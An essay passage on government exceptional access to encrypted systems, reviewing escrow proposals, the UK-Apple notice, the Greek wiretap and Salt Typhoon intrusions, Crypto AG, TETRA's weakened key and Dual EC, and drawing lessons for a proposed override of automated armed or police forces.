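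Ozzie could repair this by making each phone prove its identity to the manufacturer. That would require another key in each phone, protected by tamper-resistant hardware, but companies that sell phone-cracking tools had already got past some of Apple's protections. Clear may still be fixable, but Tromer's attack shows that an experienced engineer can publish a careful design with a central flaw, as the cryptographers had predicted in 1997.

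### One target worth a great deal of effort

If a single agency can open everybody's phone, breaking into that agency yields far more than one person's secrets, so a foreign intelligence service can justify spending years and millions of dollars on the attempt. Abelson and colleagues added in 1997 that each encrypted message would have to identify where its spare key was kept, which would show attackers where to go.

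"Keys Under Doormats", published in 2015, cites newer examples of attackers breaking into well-guarded institutions. In 2011 hackers stole master data for the security tokens that the company RSA made for logging in to computers. Others later took personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, including information on government employees that a spy could use for blackmail. A greedy, frightened or fanatical employee of the agency would not need to hack anything, because they would already have access.

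Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, designed his system around this problem. In *Lawful Device Access without Mass Surveillance Risk* (2018), he dropped the requirements that access be fast and secret. Each phone would store a copy of its unlocking secret in a part of the chip that the phone's software can write to but not read. To retrieve the secret, an investigator would have to connect equipment to the chip, keep the phone for several days, and present a code that the manufacturer releases for that one phone. The owner would be able to tell afterwards that the phone had been accessed.

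This arrangement has no master key that opens phones from a distance. A thief who stole the manufacturer's entire collection of codes would still have to steal each phone and keep it for days. That makes mass surveillance impractical. It also answers the 1997 argument about haste, since the manufacturer's staff would have days to check a warrant instead of two hours.

Savage's design addresses the premise about valuable targets better than any other proposal in the debate. The cryptographers' remaining objections concern people who have the phone, such as border guards, thieves with a buyer for the data, and police in countries that arrest journalists. The waiting time does not deter a government that has seized the phone and detained its owner. The design also relies on the chip to enforce the waiting time, and anyone trying to bypass it would have physical access to the chip. For police,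 the drawback is that the design allows no live wiretaps and no quick access to a phone in a kidnapping.

Some cryptographers instead accept that the agency may abuse its access and try to make abuse visible. In *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (2021), Green, Gabriel Kaptchuk and Gijs Van Laer described a system in which the police must post a record of each warrant to a public list before decryption will work. The mathematics enforces this rule, so a corrupt official cannot skip the step. The record need not name the suspect, but anyone could count the entries.

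The designers found that fairly standard tools are enough if police want only messages sent after the warrant takes effect. If police also want earlier messages, the system needs extractable witness encryption, which locks a message with a condition instead of a key. Here the condition would be that a valid warrant appears on the public list. No one knows how to build a practical version of this. The designers also recognised that, even with the easier system, a government that openly posted a million warrants would get a million people's messages. The list would alert the public, who would then have to act on it themselves.

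### No working design, but no proof of impossibility

The two reports assessed what engineers can do. The 1997 report described the necessary infrastructure as "far beyond the experience and current competency of the field", and the 2015 report called proposals "unworkable in practice". The people making these judgements were well placed to do so, but engineers' abilities sometimes improve. The reports did not prove that safe exceptional access is impossible, and mostly avoided saying that it is, although people often summarise them as having proved it.

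One claim holds for every design, which is that anyone who obtains all the keys, credentials and equipment a holder uses to open a message can open it too. The same is true of bank vaults, so this claim alone does not show that access is too dangerous. That conclusion also requires estimates of how likely a theft is, how much harm it would do and how much good the access would do in the meantime. Neither report gives numbers for these. "Keys Under Doormats" (2015) also compares exceptional access to making every airliner controllable from the ground, which might help in a hijacking but which nobody takes seriously because of its cost and danger. The comparison is relevant to takeover access to machines, though the paper offers it only as an analogy.

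Third-party access is already widespread. Apple holds the keys to ordinary iCloud accounts and can open them when it receives a warrant. Many employers keep spare keys to their staff's laptops, a practice that Abelson and colleagues conceded works "tolerably well" within a single well-regulated industry and country. Millions of people evidently accept the risk. But nobody has produced a way to add such access to end-to-end encryption, where only the users have keys, without giving up the protection that made people want it.

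The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* in 2018 after hearing from Ozzie, Savage and others. Their committee took neither side but offered eight questions for judging any proposal, including how useful it would be to police, how it would affect security, what it would cost and what other countries would do. Bellovin, Blaze, Landau, Rivest and Dan Boneh then applied those questions to Ozzie's proposal, Clear, and concluded that it fell short.

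In 2019 a working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace brought together former security officials and critics of exceptional access, including Landau and Rivest, two of the 2015 authors. The group rejected two extreme positions: that the search for safe access should stop, and that police cannot protect the public without access to everything. Its members saw no promising approach for messages in transit and suggested concentrating on locked phones, though they did not endorse a design for those either. Still, Landau and Rivest put their names to a document that treated phone access as worth discussing.

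After three decades, no design for access to strongly encrypted data has both withstood expert scrutiny and worked at scale. It is less clear how much this should count. Clipper reached the market and failed, and Clear attracted serious attacks within weeks, but Savage's design and the public-list system exist only on paper and have never been tested in use. Phone makers have no commercial reason to build such systems, and many of the best cryptographers do not want to. Thirty years without a working design would be stronger evidence if more people had been trying. Still, the cryptographers seem right that a government that wants to change the security of every phone in the country should have to prove its case, starting with a specification.

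### Other governments: the Apple case

The cryptographers' last premise, a political one, is that if a company builds access for one government, others will demand it, and the company will have no principled way to refuse. Abelson and colleagues asked in 2015 whether a British developer whose app had users in China would have to give access to the Chinese police. They called jurisdiction perhaps the greatest obstacle. They also noted that Britain was promising a surveillance law that would reach American companies. Parliament passed one in 2016.

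The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary give a company a "technical capability notice", an order to maintain the ability to help investigators. Early in 2025 newspapers reported that Apple had received one. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to an iCloud account on the user's devices, so that Apple cannot open the account even with a warrant. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature from British users, which appears to be how it complied with the notice, according to Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. The details of the notice are still secret.

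The order reportedly covered American users' data as well, which caused trouble with the US government. President Trump compared it to "something that you hear about with China". In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. Britain issued another order the next month. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it targeted only British users.

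The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about secret surveillance, dismissed Apple's first legal challenge because circumstances had changed. Apple brought a second in July 2026. The government still refused to confirm that any notice existed, and the tribunal ruled against the government on 19 November. In their judgment, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) also record a letter from two members of the US Congress, who complained that Britain had let Apple brief the American vice president and attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress. The tribunal has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful, and the parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

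The government argues that a judge can authorise a search of a suspect's home, and that online accounts should be no different. It told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain an ability it has had for years.

That defence unexpectedly gives the cryptographers' premise some support. Apple had long been able to open iCloud accounts, and when it offered users a way to end that ability, the British government treated the old access as something it was entitled to keep. The first order also applied beyond Britain's borders, a problem "Keys Under Doormats" had warned of in 2015. However, the case does not show one concession leading to the next, because Britain was not copying another government that had won a back door.

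However, American pressure narrowed the demand, and users outside Britain could still turn on Advanced Data Protection on 21 November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). A company can apparently weaken a service in one country and leave it unchanged in others. The separation is incomplete, since a British user's backup may contain messages from friends in France or Canada. And few governments have as much influence over London as the United States. A company facing a similar order from a country that Washington cares less about or cannot pressure might get no such help.

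### Canada, France and the United States in late 2026

Canada is close to adopting a law with comparable powers. Geist (2026) reports in *I Obviously Believe It Can* that the Senate passed Bill C-22 by 58 votes to 6 on 3 December 2026 and sent it back to the House of Commons. Senators had voted down an amendment that would have stopped the government from using those powers to make companies decrypt data or weaken encryption (Geist, 2026). The government says the bill requires no back doors and lets companies decline anything that would create a "systemic vulnerability" (*Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22*, 2026).

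In France, the argument is over whether the law should bar the state from imposing back doors on encrypted services. The Senate had added such a ban to a cybersecurity bill as article 16 bis, but the National Assembly deleted it on 10 November by 69 votes to 37, according to Baba Aissa (2026) in *Loi Résilience*. MacSouverain (2026) explains in *Chiffrement, deux démocraties, deux façons de le fragiliser* that the deletion does not itself give the state a power to demand access, and that a joint committee of the two chambers could still restore the article.

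The US Congress may vote in the second week of December on a defence bill whose Senate version includes the STOP CSAM Act, which would expose online services to more lawsuits over child sexual abuse material. In *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week’s Defense Vote*, Mullin (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation describes the Act as a threat to encrypted messaging, although it does not order anyone to build a back door.

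## Wiretapping systems used by outsiders

Exceptional access to encrypted messages is still mostly a proposal, but phone companies in most countries have had built-in wiretapping functions for decades. The history of these functions gives some idea of how well access meant for police and courts can be kept from outsiders. The two best-documented failures happened in Greece in 2004 and in the United States two decades later.

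### Greece, 2004 and 2005

On 10 March 2005, the chief executive of Vodafone Greece told two senior officials that somebody had been tapping the mobile phones of about 100 customers. The people tapped included the prime minister, Costas Karamanlis, and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs the case, largely from testimony to a parliamentary inquiry.

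Vodafone's telephone exchanges were made by the Swedish company Ericsson, which had split wiretapping between two programs. One ran inside the exchange, where it copied calls and sent the copies to a police line. The phone company's staff used the other, a management program, to enter each tap after seeing a warrant. Both programs kept a list of taps, so an auditor could compare the two lists. A tap that appeared in the exchange but not in the management program was probably illegal.

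Vodafone had only the copying software, which came with an upgrade in early 2003 even though the company had not bought the wiretapping option. Ericsson mentioned the function in a letter that came with the upgrade. To use it lawfully, Vodafone would have had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars for more hardware, software and passwords, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006). So for two years the exchanges could tap phones, but the company had no list of authorised taps to compare with the taps actually running. The Greek decree that set out procedures for lawful wiretaps took effect only on 10 March 2005, by coincidence the day the two officials heard the news.

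In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, unknown intruders installed software in three of Vodafone's exchanges. The software sent commands directly to the copying function and forwarded the copied calls to mobile phones that the intruders had registered. The intruders also hid the software from the exchanges' maintenance technicians. Only the program that Vodafone had not installed checked whether a tap was lawful, so the intruders did not need a forged warrant or a stolen police password.

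Robots that checked a court's signature themselves would avoid that weakness. But the Greek intruders also altered the exchanges' software while it was running, using a feature Ericsson provided so that technicians could make repairs without cutting off calls. A robot's software might be open to the same kind of tampering.

On 24 January 2005 the intruders updated their software, and the new version accidentally stopped some text messages from getting through. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate. Ericsson's engineers searched routine copies of the exchanges' memory, found the list of tapped numbers and reported the unauthorised software on 4 March.

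Vodafone's chief executive had the software removed four days later, which probably warned the intruders and deprived the police of their best chance of tracing the phones that received the calls. Those phones had made no calls since 4 March, the day of Ericsson's report, which may be chance, or somebody may have tipped the intruders off. Vodafone then wiped access records during an upgrade and destroyed its visitor books under a six-month retention rule. The exchanges' logs had covered only five days, because the company wanted the disk space for billing. Greece's communications privacy regulator fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006.

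Prevelakis and Spinellis could not say who was responsible. The work required rare knowledge of Ericsson's software, but an Athens company had written a considerable part of that software under contract, so many people in the city had the skills. Vodafone's head of network planning died in an apparent suicide the day before the company told the government about the taps. His family disputed that he had killed himself, and investigators had not connected him to the wiretapping. Another theory was that an American intelligence agency had placed the taps because it was worried about terrorism at the Olympics. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former US embassy official whom press reports described as a CIA officer. If the accusation is correct, the outsider who used the wiretapping system was an ally of Greece.

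### What American law requires of carriers

Vodafone Greece had not asked for its wiretapping function, but American carriers must have one under the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). Congress passed CALEA in October 1994, eight months after the US government adopted the Clipper standard. Unlike Clipper, CALEA was compulsory and applied to the network instead of the customer's phone.

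When the government has a court order or other lawful authority, a carrier must be able to:

- isolate one customer's communications and let the government intercept them as they happen
- supply the accompanying call data, such as who called whom and when
- deliver both to the government at a place away from the carrier's premises
- do all this without the customer noticing, and without exposing other customers

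The law requires a carrier to decrypt messages only if the carrier supplied the encryption and is able to undo it. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extended the rules to broadband providers and many internet phone services.

CALEA also has a safeguard that resembles an approval requirement. An interception on a carrier's premises may begin only with lawful authorisation and the active involvement of one of the carrier's employees. Congress did not want the police to be able to switch on taps remotely on their own. The employee can refuse if the paperwork looks wrong, much as a soldier can refuse an order. The software in Greece shows how an intruder might bypass that employee.

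### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is a group of hackers whom American officials link to the Chinese government. In October 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the group had broken into the networks of American phone and internet companies, including their wiretap systems.

The FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, said in a joint statement that November that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and got into the private communications of a limited number of people, most of them involved in government or politics. The agencies said the hackers had also copied some information covered by court-ordered surveillance requests.

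Only the last of these clearly concerns wiretapping. According to press reports, the hackers also obtained a nearly complete list of the phone numbers the Justice Department was tapping. The agencies did not say in their statement that anyone had used the wiretap systems to listen to calls, as the intruders in Greece did, so the hackers may have taken the list of targets from one part of the network and the conversations from another.

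In a briefing covered by Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024), a senior FBI official said the hackers had reached the systems that carriers maintain under CALEA, but had not necessarily entered through them. At two of the companies, they had explored other parts of the network first. The official would not say which national-security surveillance systems the hackers had reached, but noted that CALEA systems also handle court orders for spying on foreign powers and their agents. A foreign intelligence service would want to see those orders because they could reveal which of its people the Americans were watching.

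By the end of 2024 officials had confirmed nine American telecommunications companies as victims of the campaign. The latest FBI figures, from August 2025, are at least 200 American companies and victims in 80 countries, according to *FBI says China's Salt Typhoon hacked at least 200 US companies*. The bureau also told at least 600 organisations that the hackers had shown interest in their systems, according to DiMolfetta's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says*. None of these figures counts wiretap systems. Many of the 200 companies are not phone carriers, and the hackers may have done no more than look at some of the 600 organisations.

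The hackers may still be active. In February 2026 an FBI official called the threat "still very much ongoing", according to CyberScoop. The government's response has been uneven. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA obliged carriers to secure their networks against intruders, but it later reversed the ruling. In September 2026 senators from both parties proposed voluntary security standards with independent certification (DiMolfetta 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*).

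### The FBI's own system

On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity in one of its surveillance networks. The network held records of whom surveillance targets had been in contact with, but not what they said. The hackers exposed targets' phone numbers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026). The system also contained personal details of people under investigation, according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). Press reports have linked the breach to China, but the FBI did not name a culprit in its public statement.

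The hackers got in through a supplier to a commercial internet provider, according to the FBI's notice to Congress, as described in TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a 'Major Incident'*. The weak point in this case was on the side of the FBI, the legitimate user of the access. An override would be exposed both in the machines it controls and on the side of the people authorized to use it. A court could guard its signing key perfectly and still lose control of its records, its communications link or a contractor's laptop. A plotter who could read the court's messages might learn that a stop command was coming.

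Hackers also appear to have broken into the National Crime Information Center, an FBI database that police across the United States use, and an unclassified CIA system for analysing public information. American officials suspect a group linked to China, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). Neither target is a wiretap system, so these breaches are evidence about government security in general, not about built-in access.

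### How far the built-in access was to blame

Defenders of lawful wiretapping can fairly object that Salt Typhoon would have been a disaster even without CALEA. The hackers exploited weaknesses in ordinary Cisco routers, and many of the systems they entered lacked proper logging. The official advice to carriers afterwards was mostly routine, such as setting stronger passwords and managing equipment over a separate network. The call records that the hackers stole in bulk exist because phone companies need them for billing.

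The government also had warning of weaknesses unrelated to wiretapping. In *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, Gallagher (2026) writes that a report CISA commissioned in 2022 found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks. One was in SS7, an old system that phone networks use to exchange instructions. Former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used SS7 for some early reconnaissance but not to break in.

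Better security can help. T-Mobile caught the hackers early and largely escaped, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). Its security chief and three colleagues went to a data centre and cut a compromised machine's cable. Vodafone Greece could likewise have installed the management program, compared the two lists and kept its logs for longer than five days. Spinellis notes in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* that Matt Blaze saw the Greek case as abuse attracted by a wiretapping interface, while Steven Bellovin agreed but put more weight on logging and procedure.

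This defence is stronger on how the hackers got in than on what they found inside. The Greek intruders were skilled enough to write about 6,500 lines of code for an obscure machine, so perhaps they could also have written a function to copy calls, but every exchange already had one. In the United States, the wiretap systems gave the hackers information about surveillance targets that billing records would not have contained. Without CALEA, carriers would still have kept some record of court orders, but perhaps not in systems that a hacker could reach from a router.

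The defence also assumes that carriers can be made to secure their networks. For 30 years, American carriers had a legal duty to control who could start a wiretap. When they failed, the FBI urged Americans to use encrypted messaging, which it had complained about for years. A legislature considering an override should expect the people who run it to be about as careful as a phone company, unless there is a specific reason to expect better. Armies are far more careful with some systems than phone companies are with theirs, which might be such a reason.

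### How often it happens

Defenders can also argue that thousands of carriers have wiretapping functions and only a handful of captures are publicly known. The known cases include those in Greece and the United States, and a spying scandal in Italy, uncovered in 2006, that reportedly had 5,000 or more victims. One suspect was a former security chief at Telecom Italia who had handled magistrates' wiretap requests. In 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had broken into its systems, and in 2013 *The Washington Post* reported that the hackers had gained access to a database with years of information about American surveillance targets.

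A short list of known captures could mean that captures are rare, or that they are common but usually stay secret. If N captures have happened and each has a probability p of becoming public, the public would know of about p × N of them. Ten known cases could therefore mean about ten captures if p is close to 1, or about a hundred if p is 0.1.

The estimated risk over a system's life depends heavily on what share of captures become public. To use invented numbers, if 500 carriers have each run a wiretap system for 20 years, that makes 10,000 system-years, in which ten captures are known. If all captures become public, the risk to a system is 1 in 1,000 each year, or about 3% over 30 years. If only one in ten becomes public, the annual risk is 1 in 100 and the 30-year risk is about 26%. A legislature might accept a 3% risk for an override on its army but would be unlikely to accept 26%, and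 we cannot tell from the public record which figure is closer.

The value of p is probably well below 1. The Greek intruders might have continued for years if their update had worked. On 11 February 2005, before anybody had found their software, a routine upgrade erased it from one exchange. Companies and governments also keep quiet. CISA withheld its 2022 report for four years, although that was a warning and not a breach. American law required the FBI to tell Congress about the 2026 breach because it was a major incident, but many other countries have no such rule. However, a campaign as large as Salt Typhoon involves so many companies that somebody is likely to notice and talk. Unseen captures on that scale are therefore probably not common.

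Tests of wiretapping equipment can reveal weaknesses even when no intruder has been caught. Susan Landau, who co-wrote "Keys Under Doormats", has reported that the NSA tested CALEA-compliant phone switches before the Defense Department could use them and found security problems in every one. This is worrying, though it does not show that an enemy has used those flaws.

Even a reliable average rate of capture for phone companies' wiretapping systems would probably understate the risk to an army's override, because intruders choose their targets and an army is worth more effort than a typical carrier. Captures also aren't independent, since one group can use the same faults against many companies at once. A wiretapper has to keep using stolen access to get much from it, so defenders have months in which a failed text message might expose him. A plotter who stole a stop command would need to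 use it only once, and defenders might have nothing to notice before then.

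## Equipment weakened in secret

American carriers know about the wiretapping functions in their networks because the law requires these functions. But some manufacturers have sold security equipment with a weakness they hid from buyers. The best-documented examples are the cipher machines of the Swiss company Crypto AG, the TETRA radios that police forces use, and the firewalls of the American company Juniper Networks.

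The NSA uses the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for access through a hidden weakness that is supposed to leave equipment secure against everyone except the intended holder. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) describes the Clipper chip as an early attempt at this. An override would also need to be usable only by its intended holder, because a stop command that anybody could send might be worse than having none.

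### Crypto AG and its secret owners

In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought Crypto AG for about $5.75 million. The company sold more than 120 countries machines that encrypted diplomatic and military messages. *‘The intelligence coup of the century’* (Miller, 2020) draws on internal histories that the two agencies wrote. According to Crypto Museum, the agencies owned the company jointly from 12 June 1970 to 30 June 1994, when the CIA became the only owner. The CIA sold off the company's assets in 2018.

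The arrangement had started in 1951 as an agreement between friends. Boris Hagelin, the founder, promised the American codebreaker William Friedman that he would sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved, and older, weaker models to everyone else. In 1967 the company released an electronic machine, the H-460, whose inner workings the NSA had designed. Governments liked the modern product, and orders rose.

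A machine of this kind produces a long stream of characters that look random and uses it to scramble the message. The receiver's machine has the same key, so it produces the same stream and undoes the scrambling. The message is safe as long as an eavesdropper cannot predict the stream. Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, realized that a circuit could be designed to produce a stream that seemed endless but repeated often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, the Daily Herald's reprint of Miller's report, says this sometimes cut months of codebreaking to seconds. The company always made at least two versions of its products, and friendly governments got the secure one.

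According to the BND history, the owners also required that any weakness go undetected by the usual statistical tests. If a customer found it anyway, the company had to be able to explain it as a mistake.

In some years, including some in the 1980s, Crypto AG machines accounted for roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The agency read Egypt's messages during the Camp David peace talks in 1978. During the hostage crisis that began in Tehran the next year, its director, Bobby Ray Inman, could answer about 85% of President Carter's questions about Iran's reactions, because Iran and the Algerian mediators both used Crypto AG equipment. The Americans later intercepted more than 19,000 Iranian messages during the war with Iraq, and according to the CIA history, 80 to 90% of Iran's traffic was readable. Those who ran the operation had reason to make it look good, but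 Dover and Aldrich note in *Cryptography and the Global South* that many senior officials, including Inman, confirmed the material.

The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, because they suspected the company's links to the West.

### Others who could read the messages

Crypto AG's owners read the weakened machines' messages by using powerful computers and their knowledge of how the ciphers worked, not a secret key. Any other state with the same knowledge and computing power could read the messages too.

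The BND deliberately shared some of that knowledge. Jacobs (2020), in *Maximator*, describes a secret alliance in which West Germany told Denmark, Sweden, the Netherlands and later France how the weakened ciphers worked. Each member then had to find its own way to break them. During the 1982 Falklands War between Argentina and Britain, a Dutch specialist travelled to GCHQ to explain the machines that Argentina's navy and diplomats used.

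The Soviet Union also seems to have read messages sent on the weakened machines. According to Dover and Aldrich, the KGB got its best intelligence during the Lebanon crisis of the 1980s from the cables of people like the ambassador of Greece, a NATO member, who used a Crypto AG machine. The evidence comes from a KGB defector, East German files and a BND officer's recollections, and it doesn't show how much Moscow read overall. The CIA apparently did not know about it for decades. If the account is right, the weakness that the CIA put in an ally's machines also helped its main adversary.

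### The arrest of Hans Bühler

Some of the company's own engineers noticed something was wrong. Peter Frutiger apparently repaired Syria's machines on his own initiative, and the chief executive fired him in 1977 after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. Another engineer, Mengia Caflisch, designed a cipher so strong that it worried the NSA. The factory built 50 machines with it before managers noticed, and the company sold those machines to banks.

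Outsiders also had clues. The American journalist James Bamford described the company's dealings with the NSA in a 1982 book. Four years later, President Reagan said publicly that the United States had precise evidence of Libya's part in the bombing of a Berlin disco, which implied that the United States was reading Libyan messages. Miller describes Reagan's statement as a blow to the Crypto AG operation. But Jacobs's Dutch intelligence sources never saw Libyan traffic from Crypto AG machines, and they suspect the bombers used a different cipher.

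In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of Crypto AG's best salesmen, and interrogated him for nine months about the machines. He knew nothing about the weaknesses or the owners. Iran released him after the company paid $1 million, which the BND secretly supplied. The CIA refused to contribute, citing the US policy against paying ransoms. Crypto AG then dismissed Bühler, who told journalists what he suspected. The Nation Thailand, in a reprint of another *Washington Post* article, reports that CIA officials backed a plan to wear him down with a lawsuit. He eventually signed a settlement in which he falsely said that his accusations had no basis.

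At least six countries, including Argentina, Italy and Saudi Arabia, cancelled or suspended their contracts, though Iran started buying again almost immediately. The BND feared exposure and sold its half to the CIA for $17 million.

Customers stayed even after such a warning. Dover and Aldrich point out that replacing the equipment was expensive and that the alternatives might have been no better. Many governments were also more afraid of their neighbours than of Washington; Pakistan, for example, worried mainly about India. When Argentina's experts demonstrated a flaw to the company's chief executive in person, they accepted a repair that did not really work, on condition that he not warn his other Latin American customers. Argentina wanted to use the flaw to spy on them.

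According to SecurityWeek, Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company, and had benefited from the arrangement, but the government learned of it only in late 2019. The parliamentary inquiry, Swiss Parliament (2020), found that the service's director in 2019 had heard nothing about the matter from his predecessor. Swissinfo reports that the inquiry considered the operation itself legal. Ministers and legislators could likewise be unaware of a secret override in an automated army or police force.

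### What the holders did about abuses

People who want an override hope that its holder will act when a government turns on its own citizens. The CIA and the BND had inside knowledge of several governments that did so. In the 1970s Argentina, Chile, Brazil and three neighbours jointly hunted down opponents in a campaign called Operation Condor, which they coordinated over Crypto AG machines. Argentina's military regime persecuted more than 30,000 people, according to Dover and Aldrich.

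The documents journalists obtained show no substantial American effort to expose or stop these crimes. The government did tell its ambassadors in 1976 to express serious concern about Condor's assassination plans. But a CIA memo from that year suggests that officials cared more about killings abroad than about the much larger number inside South America, and that the agency worried about being embarrassed. That same year, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told Argentina's foreign minister, "We want you to succeed."

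The agencies' histories largely omit the subject, and the journalists' source allowed them to publish only excerpts, so the documents may leave out some quiet interventions. Former officials also defend the inaction. One compared it to the Second World War, when the Allies sometimes let a German attack go ahead rather than reveal that they were reading German messages. Anyone who reads messages in secret faces this difficulty. It is less of a problem for a court that grounds police drones, because everybody can see the drones land and the court has no secret source to protect.

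The difference in loyalties is harder to overcome. The states with secret access to Crypto AG's weakened machines benefited from it for nearly half a century, longer than cryptographers' warnings about such access might suggest. But they were foreign states with their own reasons to keep the machines in use and, in some cases, to support the regimes that bought them. Argentines imprisoned by the regime did not know that the CIA was listening and had no way to ask it for help.

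### TETRA and the 32-bit key

Crypto AG's weaknesses exposed diplomats and armies, while a weakness in the TETRA radio standard exposed police forces, utilities and the public that relies on them. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) developed TETRA in the 1990s, and most of the world's police forces use it, according to Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*.

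ETSI originally provided four ciphers and showed them only to manufacturers and others who signed a confidentiality agreement. European police use one called TEA2, and police in friendly countries outside Europe can get TEA3. TEA4 is hardly used. Police and armies in countries that Europe considers unfriendly, such as Iran, can buy only TEA1, as *Encryption made for police and military radios may be easily cracked* explains. But TEA1 is also the commercial version, so pipelines, railways and electric grids rely on it, including some in the United States.

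Three researchers at the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue extracted the secret ciphers from a Motorola radio. In July 2023 they announced that TEA1 takes a key of 80 bits, or binary digits, and reduces it to 32 bits before using it. The difference is enormous:

- An 80-bit key has 2^80 possible values, about 1.2 × 10^24.
- A 32-bit key has 2^32 possible values, about 4.3 billion.

The reduction makes the search about 281 trillion (2^48) times shorter. The researchers found the shortened key in about a minute on an ordinary laptop. At the same speed, searching all the 80-bit keys would take more than 500 million years.

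The researchers who found five vulnerabilities in TETRA reported them to the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre in December 2021 and went public after a disclosure process of about 18 months, according to Critical Comms' *Five TETRA vulnerabilities found, as full findings released*.

ETSI rejected the word "backdoor". Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired its technical body for TETRA, told Zero Day that TEA1 had to meet export rules and that ETSI would have preferred a stronger key. A cipher with a full 80 bits of strength "wouldn't be exportable", he said. According to Crypto Museum, one of the developers also said that the reduction in key strength was a condition of export approval and was clearly visible in the code. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* says TEA1 was apparently "intentionally weakened" but considers the label "backdoor" debatable.

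The label "backdoor" fits better than ETSI allows. Somebody deliberately shortened the key, which let outsiders get past the protection customers thought they had bought. ETSI's strongest point, made by a spokeswoman, was that manufacturers knew about the reduction and could have told customers how to protect themselves. But the manufacturers had signed confidentiality agreements, and the product still nominally had an 80-bit key. Some governments did know. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) reports that a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2006, about Italian plans to sell TETRA radios to Iran, describes the encryption as "less than 40-bits".

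Murgatroyd also thought that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. According to Crypto Museum, the researchers responded by breaking TEA1 on a laptop from 1998. Even if he was right about the 1990s, this type of weakness gets easier to exploit every year. If computing power doubles every 18 months, as Murgatroyd assumed, it grows about 100,000-fold in 25 years. A government may at first be the only party with a powerful enough computer, but others will get one while the equipment is still in use.

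For an automated force, the most worrying part is that an eavesdropper might also be able to give orders. TETRA does not put a digital signature on each transmission, and the researchers said that someone who had broken the key could send messages as well as listen. In an industrial network, those messages could be commands to machines. Murgatroyd replied that sending false messages was much harder, because an attacker would need a false base station and the network checks that base stations are genuine. The researchers disputed this. If they are right, whoever weakened TEA1 so that governments could listen also made it easier for strangers to operate a circuit breaker or a railway switch. (TETRA has a stop command too. A police force can remotely disable a lost or stolen radio, for a time or permanently.)

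ETSI had begun work on a revised standard before it heard from the researchers, and it produced three replacement ciphers. At first it kept them secret too, on the "strong recommendation" of governments. Murgatroyd said he knew of no attacks on TETRA, but he agreed with his interviewer that an intelligence agency would not announce one. In November 2023 ETSI said it would publish all the ciphers, old and new. *Cryptanalysis* has since pointed to parallels with TEA1's short key in TEA4 and in TEA7, one of the replacements.

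In the 2023 interview, Murgatroyd also said that users who needed high security should add end-to-end encryption on top of the radio's own cipher. In 2025 the Dutch researchers reported that one version of this extra layer started with a stronger key than TETRA's ciphers use but reduced it to 56 bits. The layer came from an industry association, not ETSI. Its users had bought it because they did not want to depend on the standard cipher.

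### Dual EC and the secret relation

Anyone who learned the design of Crypto AG's machines or TEA1, and had enough computing power, could break the encryption. The weakness in Dual EC was more sophisticated, because the design was public and still only one party seemed able to exploit it.

Dual EC is a random-number generator. Computers need unpredictable numbers to make encryption keys, and a generator calculates a long series of them from a small secret called its state. An eavesdropper who learns the state can calculate all the later numbers and the keys made from them. The NSA designed Dual EC, and NIST included it in a standard in 2006.

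The generator uses two public constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. The points can be multiplied by ordinary numbers. Multiplying is easy, but there is no practical way to work backwards from the result to the number. When the state is s, the generator does two things:

- It calculates sQ, which becomes the output.
- It calculates sP, which becomes the next state.

Suppose whoever chose the constants knows a number d such that P = dQ. When she sees the output sQ, she can multiply it by d to get the next state, since d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP. She can then predict every later output.

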